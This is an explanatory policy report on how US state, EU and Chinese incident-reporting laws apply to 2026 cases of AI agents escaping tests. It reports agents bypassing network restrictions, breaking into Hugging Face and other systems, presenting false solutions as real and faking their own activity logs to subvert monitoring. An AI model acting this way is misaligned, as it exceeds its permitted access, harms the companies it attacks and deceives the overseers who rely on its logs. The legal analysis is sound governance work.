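In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, applied the definition to OpenAI's case soon after the company took responsibility. They concluded that the state laws arguably did not require a report. The first three categories did not apply because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena then divided the fourth category into three elements.

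They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since the agents had bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information. But one could also argue that the agents had simply used every available means to solve the task. In July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The evidence of deception is now stronger. METR found that most of the agents aimed to pass off a false solution as a real one. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR also found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs matter more legally because the statute requires deception used to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A false answer deceives whoever marks the test, and breaking through a network restriction defeats a control without necessarily deceiving anyone. Falsifying a log that the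 developer uses to monitor its agents comes much closer to the statute's wording.

Under the second element, the statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question. The breach took place during an evaluation, but as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not designed it to elicit deception or an attack on a real company, so they considered this element arguably met. Mission Local describes the law more loosely, as covering incidents outside an evaluation. If officials read it that way, they would exclude most of the break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026, because those happened during tests.

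Arnold and Llerena thought the third element, materially increased catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to satisfy. An agent that can hack on its own is more dangerous than one that can't, but most improvements in AI capabilities increase the potential for harm in a similar way. The breach caused no injuries and limited financial loss, so it seemed far from an event that could kill 50 people.

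There is a reasonable opposing case, because the definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both. But it remains uncertain whether the breach demonstrated a greater chance of harm on the scale the law requires. The statute doesn't specify how large an increase is "material" or what to compare it with.

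Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. That conclusion may have been right, but he gave it 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed accounts, when the public did not yet have most of the evidence about deception.

Even if the breach had qualified, California's deadline would have achieved little. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after the company's public announcement. The law would also have required less detail than the announcement gave. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, also after the announcement.

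### The circularity objection

Before a company knows whether it must report an event under the fourth category, it has to decide whether the model was deceptive, which may require reading thousands of pages of reasoning, and whether the behaviour increased the risk of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this kind of information. If a company has to establish how serious an event was before it is required to report it, the authorities may hear nothing about the cases that most need investigation.

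California's 15-day deadline makes the problem worse because it starts when a developer discovers "the critical safety incident". A company that has discovered strange behaviour but hasn't finished analysing it can argue that the 15 days haven't begun. New York and Illinois partly fix this, because their deadlines can start once the company knows enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if its lawyers haven't reached a conclusion. But that belief must still cover every element of the definition, including the increase in catastrophic risk.

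A company owes a report only if every element is present, so doubt about any of them lowers the chance that a report is due. Suppose a company's lawyers see a 60 per cent chance that a court would find deception, a 90 per cent chance that it would find the test wasn't designed to elicit it, and a 30 per cent chance that it would find increased catastrophic risk. If these judgements are independent, the chance that the company owes a report is about 16 per cent (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.3). At the maximum for a first violation, the expected fine for not reporting is about $160,000, and less if the state might never find out. A cautious company might still file, since the form is short and confidential. But a report could prompt an investigation, and the reporting rules offer no safe harbour.

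Every reporting duty requires someone to judge whether an event meets a threshold. The difficulty here comes from the kind of facts the threshold uses. NHTSA's crash order uses facts such as whether an airbag deployed, which a carmaker can establish without knowing why the car crashed. Similarly, an AI developer can tell whether an agent entered another company's server long before it can tell why. A duty based on such visible facts would mostly avoid the circularity but would also produce more reports of events that turn out to be minor.

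### The defence of a narrow threshold

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. This limit makes sense for an agency that handles emergencies. Its staff need to hear about a model that is helping someone build a weapon, but they could do little with thousands of reports of AI agents opening the wrong web page.

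Cost and politics also shaped the threshold. SB 53 succeeded a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. To address opposition to the new bill, lawmakers limited some categories of incident to events that cause actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, among other changes listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Anthropic supported the bill, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed it, and several business groups wanted further amendments. A stricter bill might have met another veto. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

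When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the act with California's law.

The first version, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, covered any case where a frontier model acted autonomously without a user's request, if this gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". It also covered thefts of model weights and critical failures of technical controls on the same condition. Hochul's criticism of the wording was reasonable, since agents constantly take small steps that no user has specifically requested. But the breach would have fitted this version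 much more easily, because nobody would have had to prove deception. Someone would still have had to show an increased risk, so the first version was also partly circular.

The narrow definition almost certainly reduces the number of reports and the cost of handling them. The case that it adds legal certainty is much weaker. The first three categories are fairly clear, but the fourth depends on the meaning of "deceptive" and "materially increased", and two specialists in AI law who worked through it could not reach a clear answer. If certainty were the main aim, lawmakers could have required reports of specific listed events, such as unauthorised access to an outside system.

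The effort of filing a report is also a weak reason for such a high threshold, as Arnold and Llerena argue, because the form requires so little. They would keep strict definitions for more burdensome disclosures. They add that a government learns little it doesn't already know if only mass harm triggers reporting. That goes slightly too far, since officials investigating a poisoning or a cyberattack might not realise that an AI model had contributed, and a report from the developer could then be very valuable.

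### The first year in California

Cal OES has an online portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. According to the agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, developers also use the portal to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Large developers must normally submit a summary every three months. These summaries could alert officials to problems that don't meet the incident threshold, but only if the company has assessed the relevant risk and includes what it found.

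By early December 2026, California had not published its first yearly summary of incident reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She was referring to the whole law, not just incident reporting. In September, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach.

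In September, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, noted in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public had learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, hacked companies and government evaluators. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no breakout so far had clearly met the states' definition. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

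In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a review by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues of how California should implement SB 53. The review describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. The review lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape the system for years, and it concludes that California will need to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. Its criticism of the reporting system carries more weight because Singer supports the law's basic design and co-wrote the 2025 policy report that first outlined this approach.

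Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the required review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not require officials to reconsider what counts as a critical safety incident. New York has more room to adjust, because Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) allows the state's new office to consider further reporting requirements, including information after a critical safety incident. The office could probably ask for a fuller follow-up report, but it would still have to use the statute's definition of such an incident.

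California's first summary will contain only anonymised and combined information. There are so few frontier developers that almost any detail about an incident could identify the company, so the summary may be little more than a count. A count of zero could mean that no incidents met the reporting threshold or that companies didn't report the ones that did. The reporting section of SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to check by inspecting a developer's incident log.

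## Duties to report in the European Union and China

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, and so must companies that supply AI for sensitive uses such as hiring. Only the duty on model developers had any practical effect in 2026, when OpenAI notified the European Commission of the Hugging Face breach under it. No other compulsory AI reporting system is known to have received a report on that year's break-ins. China also requires AI companies to report, but mainly unlawful content and attacks on networks. Wei and Heim found that no other jurisdiction had a reporting mandate for general-purpose AI in July 2025.

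### Article 55 and Article 73

Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the developer must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them. It must do so "without undue delay" and send the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The duty to "keep track of" incidents makes a basic log compulsory, but only for serious ones.

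Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. The supplier must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a kind of product-safety regulator, in the country where it happened. The supplier normally has 15 days after learning of the incident, but 10 if someone has died and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

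EU lawmakers have postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply, the reporting duty in Article 73 covers almost no systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the December 2027 date for a related duty to assess how systems for the listed uses affect people's rights.

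One event could eventually fall under both articles. If a recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model rejected every applicant from one ethnic group, the tool's supplier would report to a national authority under Article 73, and the model's developer might also have to report to the AI Office under Article 55. The break-ins of 2026 did not involve high-risk systems, so only Article 55 is relevant to them.

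Both duties use the same definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

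This threshold is much lower than the American one for catastrophic risk, since a single serious injury is enough. But the definition lists only harms that have already happened, and doesn't mention near misses, stolen model weights or a model that deceives its developer. DLA Piper says the Act also leaves many of the terms undefined or vague, which industry has criticised.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

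The Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that explains how a developer can meet its duties. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office expects developers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. A company that hasn't signed is still bound by Article 55. Meta, for example, declined to sign in 2025 but must report serious incidents.

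Signing mainly replaces the Act's vague wording with specific deadlines. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm and runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

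The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then file a final report within 60 days of the resolution. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July 2026, so if the five-day deadline applied, its first report was due by 25 July. If it had filed that day and resolved the incident on 1 October, it would have owed updates by 22 August and 19 September and a final report by 30 November.

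The Code also requires a report to cover the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective action and a root-cause analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. California, New York and Illinois ask only for a "short and plain statement". Signatories must also keep the records for at least five years, check the press, research papers and incident databases for cases they may have missed, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report.

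Near misses don't appear in the Act, but Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that they appear three times in the Code. Signatories must consider them when they identify risks, when they decide whether to update their report on a model, and when they judge whether their safety framework still works. Signatories therefore have to keep track of near misses but don't have to report them.

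Both the Code and the Commission's reporting template state that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis argues that this makes it easier for a company to report a doubtful case. This assurance probably helps a little, but it is much weaker than a safe harbour because it doesn't stop the Commission from using the report in an investigation.

### The first cases

Commission officials told reporters at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before the public heard, according to a news story on Euronext's website. OpenAI disclosed its incident publicly on 21 July, so the Commission must have heard within about a day of OpenAI discovering it. That is well within the Code's deadline if an informal notice counts as a first report.

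Services Australia, by contrast, did not hear about the break-in at its Medicare portal until 29 days after OpenAI had documented it. The European law may explain some of the difference, but OpenAI also had little to gain by delaying its report to the Commission, because Hugging Face had already published its own warning and gone to the police. In the Medicare case, nobody in Australia knew about the break-in.

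On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in part by trying to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

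Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the law isn't clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, though its headline implies that OpenAI broke the rules. On OpenAI's account, nothing happened that the Act's definition covers. Even on the researchers' account, an attempted break-in that caused no serious harm would be a near miss, which the Act doesn't require anyone to report. The missing report is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI broke the law, but it strongly suggests that the law can leave a regulator to learn of an attempted attack from outsiders.

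Accounts contradict each other on whether OpenAI reported its agents' takeover of a German wiki, where researchers found that the agents had made about 18,000 posts over two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* attributes the news of the filing to the Commission, and Hennis dates the confirmation to 7 September and names the spokesperson, Thomas Regnier. But Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki, and linked to its earlier article on a Commission warning that incident reporting was "not just a tick-box". Hennis quotes Regnier using the same phrase, so the two versions may come from the same briefing.

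The disagreement over whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident affects how one judges the company. If it did, it reported an event that fits none of the Act's four categories, since nobody was hurt and the wiki was dormant. If it didn't, it reported only its most serious known incident, which Euractiv takes as a sign that the company interprets the duty narrowly. A public list of reports, even without their contents, would settle the question. The Commission has not disclosed when any report on the wiki arrived or which provision it cited.

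### When the AI Office asked, and about what

The duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Press accounts differ on when the AI Office first sent requests for information, who received them and what they covered.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, which fits two articles from 26 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received one. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, but only some developers of the most advanced models were asked about safety and security. Far fewer than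 30 companies therefore had to answer questions about security. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said these questions concerned model theft, outside evaluators' access and the monitoring of models after release.

Virkkunen didn't name any recipients in August. In October she named OpenAI and Anthropic and mentioned several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Two days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating the two American companies over the break-ins, although no formal investigation had begun. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, adds that the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

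In November the Commission confirmed that it had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes very similar questions but dates them to October.

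The most likely explanation is that the AI Office asked broad questions on 24 August and asked about the incidents themselves in October or November. If so, it did not formally demand basic facts, such as the number of incidents, until at least two months after the breach. A developer that followed the Code closely would have supplied many of those facts for each serious incident without being asked, but the AI Office can't count incidents that a company decides not to report.

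A company must answer a formal request. If it doesn't, the Commission can issue a further demand and then a fine. The Commission can also test a model itself, order specific changes and, as a last resort, fine the company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its annual worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

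### Was the breach reportable?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test, mostly with an unreleased model. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper from the German think tank cep, argues that the reporting duty therefore probably didn't apply. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that lawmakers had not foreseen agents escaping from tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as a product in service.

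Some of the agents, however, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, argues that OpenAI must report serious incidents involving Sol because the model is available in Europe. This argument is strong if Sol was already on sale when the test began, because the exemption covers only what a developer does before release. OpenAI could still argue that the unreleased model did most of the damage, but it would then have to show that Sol's part in the attack was too small to matter.

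The Commission has made an argument that doesn't depend on Sol. An anonymous official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It also told MLex (2026) that internal use alone might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately.

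If a duty arises only when an escape affects the EU market, OpenAI would not have had to report the message board in May, or an agent that broke into only an Australian government portal. If internal use is enough to trigger the duty, it could cover any serious incident inside a developer's offices. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, told MLex that deciding case by case is "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if its exemption covered agents that break out of their tests.

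Even if the Act applies, the breach must meet the definition of a serious incident. Nobody was hurt, and a site that hosts AI models isn't obviously critical infrastructure. Arguably, copying private code and credentials seriously harmed Hugging Face's property, or the agents' access to internal data breached the EU's data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. Neither argument is certain to succeed, because the stolen data was limited, according to the public record.

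The Code avoids this difficulty by listing serious cybersecurity breaches alongside the Act's own categories and applying the five-day deadline to them. OpenAI signed the whole Code, so the company appears to have agreed to report a breach like this one. But a voluntary code can't widen a legal definition. A developer that hadn't signed could accept that its agents had broken into another company and still deny that the Act required a report.

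Commission guidance can't fully close this gap either, because it isn't binding. The Commission can state that it regards cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the EU's courts could read the definition more narrowly. The Commission's most detailed text on reporting, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), concerns high-risk systems and was apparently still a draft in early December 2026.

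*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Both conclusions are plausible given the facts of the case. The agents used a model on sale in Europe as well as an unreleased one, the victim had European customers, and the developer had signed the Code. A similar attack could be just as dangerous but involve only an unreleased model, a victim with no European business, and a developer that had not signed the Code.

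The Commission may never have to decide whether OpenAI owed a report. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks as well as to report incidents, so the Commission could penalise OpenAI for poor precautions alone. Other developers would then still not know what they have to report.

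### China's rules

China's AI rules mostly concern the content that AI systems produce. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company that discovers unlawful content from its service must promptly remove it, retrain or adjust the model if necessary, and report to the authorities. It must also report users who misuse the service. Separate rules govern "deep synthesis", which covers synthetic images, audio, video and text. They require companies to remove illegal or harmful material, keep records and report in good time to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

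The Future of Life Institute observes that the measures on generative AI aren't directly tied to catastrophic risks. The measures clearly cover an agent that writes a banned political text, but probably not one that escapes from a test and breaks into a server. They also don't apply to companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Chinese law therefore has a gap for internal research, similar to the one lawyers are debating in Europe.

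The cybersecurity rules are more relevant to the incidents of 2026. The Cyberspace Administration's measures on reporting national cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, apply to companies that run networks in China, including AI developers. Most companies must report an incident above a set severity, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information, within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must do so within one hour. A company that can't yet explain the cause may report the basic facts first and add the rest later, but it must submit a full report within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

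Such short deadlines work only because the first report requires so little information. These rules are designed for the owner of the damaged network. If agents broke into a Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face and the attack was grave enough, the host would have to report it within hours of noticing it. The host might not know whose agents were responsible, as Hugging Face didn't in July. The agents' developer would clearly have to report only if the agents had also damaged its own systems, and perhaps not even then if the damage was small.

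Very little is publicly known about how Chinese AI companies use these channels. In its comparison of companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute describes the legal requirements for DeepSeek and Alibaba but no actual reports. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, told the institute that it has a round-the-clock duty roster, a named incident commander and a protocol for contacting the relevant government agencies within 24 hours. This is more preparation than many companies disclose, but the description comes from Z.ai itself and doesn't show whether the company has ever reported an incident.

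### What happens to a report

| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | China, AI content rules | China, cybersecurity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models with systemic risk | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Providers of generative AI and deep synthesis services | Companies that run networks |
| Who receives it | The AI Office | National market surveillance authorities | The internet regulator and other authorities | The internet regulator, or a sector's authority and the police |
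| First report | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 2 to 15 days | Promptly | 1 to 4 hours |
| Main use | Checking the developer's safety measures | Correcting or withdrawing a product | Removing content and adjusting the model | Containing the attack |

In the EU, the AI Office discusses incident reports with the developers that file them. Regnier said a company has to be precise about the measures it intends to take. The Commission told MLex that it was also working on the incidents with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The AI Office can follow up a vague report with a formal request, a power that the reporting section of California's law doesn't give Cal OES.

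The unit enforcing these rules has limited capacity. It had 36 people when its powers began, The Next Web reported. A panel of 60 independent experts advises it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. In October, members of that panel warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported. In November, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' statements about themselves.

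The AI Office has sources other than the developers. Mätzler writes that it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. An engineer can therefore write to the AI Office without her employer's consent, as a pilot can write to NASA. Unlike NASA, the AI Office can fine the company she reports on.

Under the draft guidance on Article 73, reports should warn authorities early about harmful patterns and hold suppliers to account, two of the purposes that Wei and Heim found hard to combine. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that failing to report under Article 73 can bring the same maximum fine as under Article 55, and that authorities may publish their enforcement actions. Other companies could learn from a published decision, but it would probably arrive long after they needed the warning.

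None of these duties, European or Chinese, requires a company to warn other developers, so other developers learn from a report only if the authority passes on its lessons. The AI Office could do this without naming anyone, for instance by telling every developer to check whether agents can pass messages through a package server. It has already sent questions to many developers, so it has a list of companies to write to. But there is no public sign that it sent such a warning in 2026. Other developers learned the details of the Hugging Face breach from the reports that OpenAI and METR chose to publish.

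*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the assessment for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. At the end of August 2026, fewer than 30 per cent of the countries (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment relies on public information, so it may miss confidential arrangements. It found the exchange of information between countries particularly weak. Officials in Beijing may therefore not know about an incident reported in Brussels, even if a Chinese developer is running the same kind of test.

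## Proposals to widen the duty to report

Hardly any of the AI break-ins of 2026 clearly triggered a legal duty to report. Researchers have proposed ways to change that, and governments have begun to respond, so far mainly with demands and draft laws. The proposals differ over which events and companies to cover and what an authority should do with a report.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

In September 2026 GovAI made seven recommendations for improving the reporting laws of the EU and the American states:

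1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to establish whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
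7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and pass the lessons on to the rest of the industry.

The first two proposals would have brought most of the year's break-ins under a duty to report. The second would also end the argument in Europe over whether the AI Act covers an agent that escapes from an internal test. The fourth addresses a problem Hugging Face had in July, when it could see what the agents were doing but not who ran them. For example, a developer could help by keeping records that link each agent's internet traffic to a particular test run.

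Arnold and Llerena would select reportable events by how much the government or the public could learn from them about risk. Their candidates include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of a company's safety or security measures. A company would have to report a stolen model or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Deception would be enough to require a report but wouldn't be necessary. In the state laws, the only category that doesn't require harm requires the company to establish deception.

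Selecting events by how much people can learn from them is a sensible aim but would make a poor legal test, because two companies could honestly disagree about what is unexpected. Arnold and Llerena would therefore give an agency limited power to write detailed rules. The agency could add a new kind of event after the first few cases and drop any kind that people had come to understand well.

They also want regular reports on models that companies use only internally, which are often more capable than the public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. They cite METR's argument that periodic reports save time and remove the incentive to rush an assessment just before a release.

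CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes a hybrid regime that relies more on voluntary reports and also takes reports from journalists and watchdog groups. A single national framework would set minimum requirements, which agencies in each sector could adapt. CSET worries that separate state and industry rules would produce data that can't be compared. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted identical definitions, which reduces this risk for frontier models. The risk remains serious for AI in hospitals, banks and schools, which answer to different regulators.

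### Open models and deployed agents

The developer of an open model, which anyone can download, can't see what people do with their copies, so a duty that applies only to developers will miss many incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026) make this case to New York in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, on behalf of the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang find this more concerning than the Hugging Face breach.

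They also object to using the computing power spent on training to decide which models to cover. A small model with access to a company's email and bank account can do more damage than a larger one that only answers questions. They would consider how independently an agent acts, where people use it and what tools it has.

Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, which would include a model's developer, the company that builds an agent on the model, and the business that uses the agent. If an accounting firm's agent, built on an open model, emailed clients' tax records to strangers, the accountants would probably notice first, the agent's maker might be able to fix the fault, and the model's developer might never hear about it.

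Widening the duty to report is difficult because so many businesses would be involved. People had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and a small firm has no staff to work out whether a strange email is a reportable incident. Matias and Zhang propose building infrastructure that makes reporting easier. CSET's hybrid regime would also suit small businesses if they had to report only grave harm and could report other incidents voluntarily.

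### The warning of May 2026 under two designs

In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Nobody had been hurt, and no law in force clearly required a report. The table shows what might have happened under two of the proposals. It rests on three assumptions: the team saw this on 26 May, GovAI's design uses New York's 72-hour deadline, and under Arnold and Llerena's design the event goes into a quarterly report due 15 days after the quarter ends.

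| | GovAI | Arnold and Llerena |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | The reporting authority | The reporting authority |
| Report due | 29 May | 15 July |
| Time relative to the breach of 11 to 13 July | 43 days before it began | 2 days after it ended |
| What OpenAI must do | Preserve the records and plan a repair | Summarise the event, then answer questions |
| What the authority can do | Check the repair and warn other developers | Investigate and warn vulnerable companies |

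Under GovAI's design, the alert of 27 June would have required a second report by 30 June. The authority would then have known that the behaviour had continued for a month, and could have asked why OpenAI was letting the run go on. The preserved records might also have shown that agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts in May, which OpenAI discovered only later. That would have been a good reason to contact Hugging Face before the breach.

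An independent investigation would probably have come too late. The agents' takeover of Artifactory, discovered on 5 July, was the first event that looked serious enough for one. A report on the takeover would have been due on 8 July, the day after OpenAI restarted the tests. GovAI's seven recommendations also don't include a power to stop a run.

The quarterly report fails here because of its timing. Arnold and Llerena expect faster reports of the most severe incidents, but nobody seems to have thought in May that this incident was one of them. Periodic reports suit patterns that develop over months. A law that used them would also need a short list of events that always require quick notice, such as an agent reaching the internet from an environment where its developer had meant to block access.

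Under CSET's regime, OpenAI would have been required to report the incident only if the government had put such events on the mandatory list. Otherwise, someone at OpenAI would have had to decide to report it voluntarily. In each case, officials would have received a brief account of agents leaving each other notes, and they could have dismissed it as easily as OpenAI's on-call staff did.

### What the White House demanded

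In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted visa applications, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents and remedy any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

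The demand had no clear legal basis. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires such reports, and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, described the threatened consequences as unspecified. The accord AI companies signed with President Trump in September was also nonbinding, though he called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission has raised the possibility of legal action over unsafe AI products, but such a case would concern the product more than any failure to report.

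Political pressure may still persuade companies that want the government's goodwill to report incidents. But if a demand doesn't define an incident, careful companies have little guidance on what to report, and a company that doesn't want to report can easily argue that an event doesn't count.

The task force asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to design a process for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It also gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. If the process covers every jailbreak, the government could receive an enormous number of reports, so Michael will need to set a threshold. In November he discussed progress on national standards for developers, including the reporting of safety incidents, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing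 Reuters, described these as possible approaches, not rules.

### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can turn the White House's demand into a general legal duty, and two House bills would partly do so. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in late June 2026, about three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed its breach (KTBB, *Rep. Moran introduces AI bill*, 2026). *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a bill that would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. Such a duty can apply before anything goes wrong, for example when a test shows that a model can write a computer worm. It might not cover a weak model that causes trouble because someone gave it a password it should not have had.

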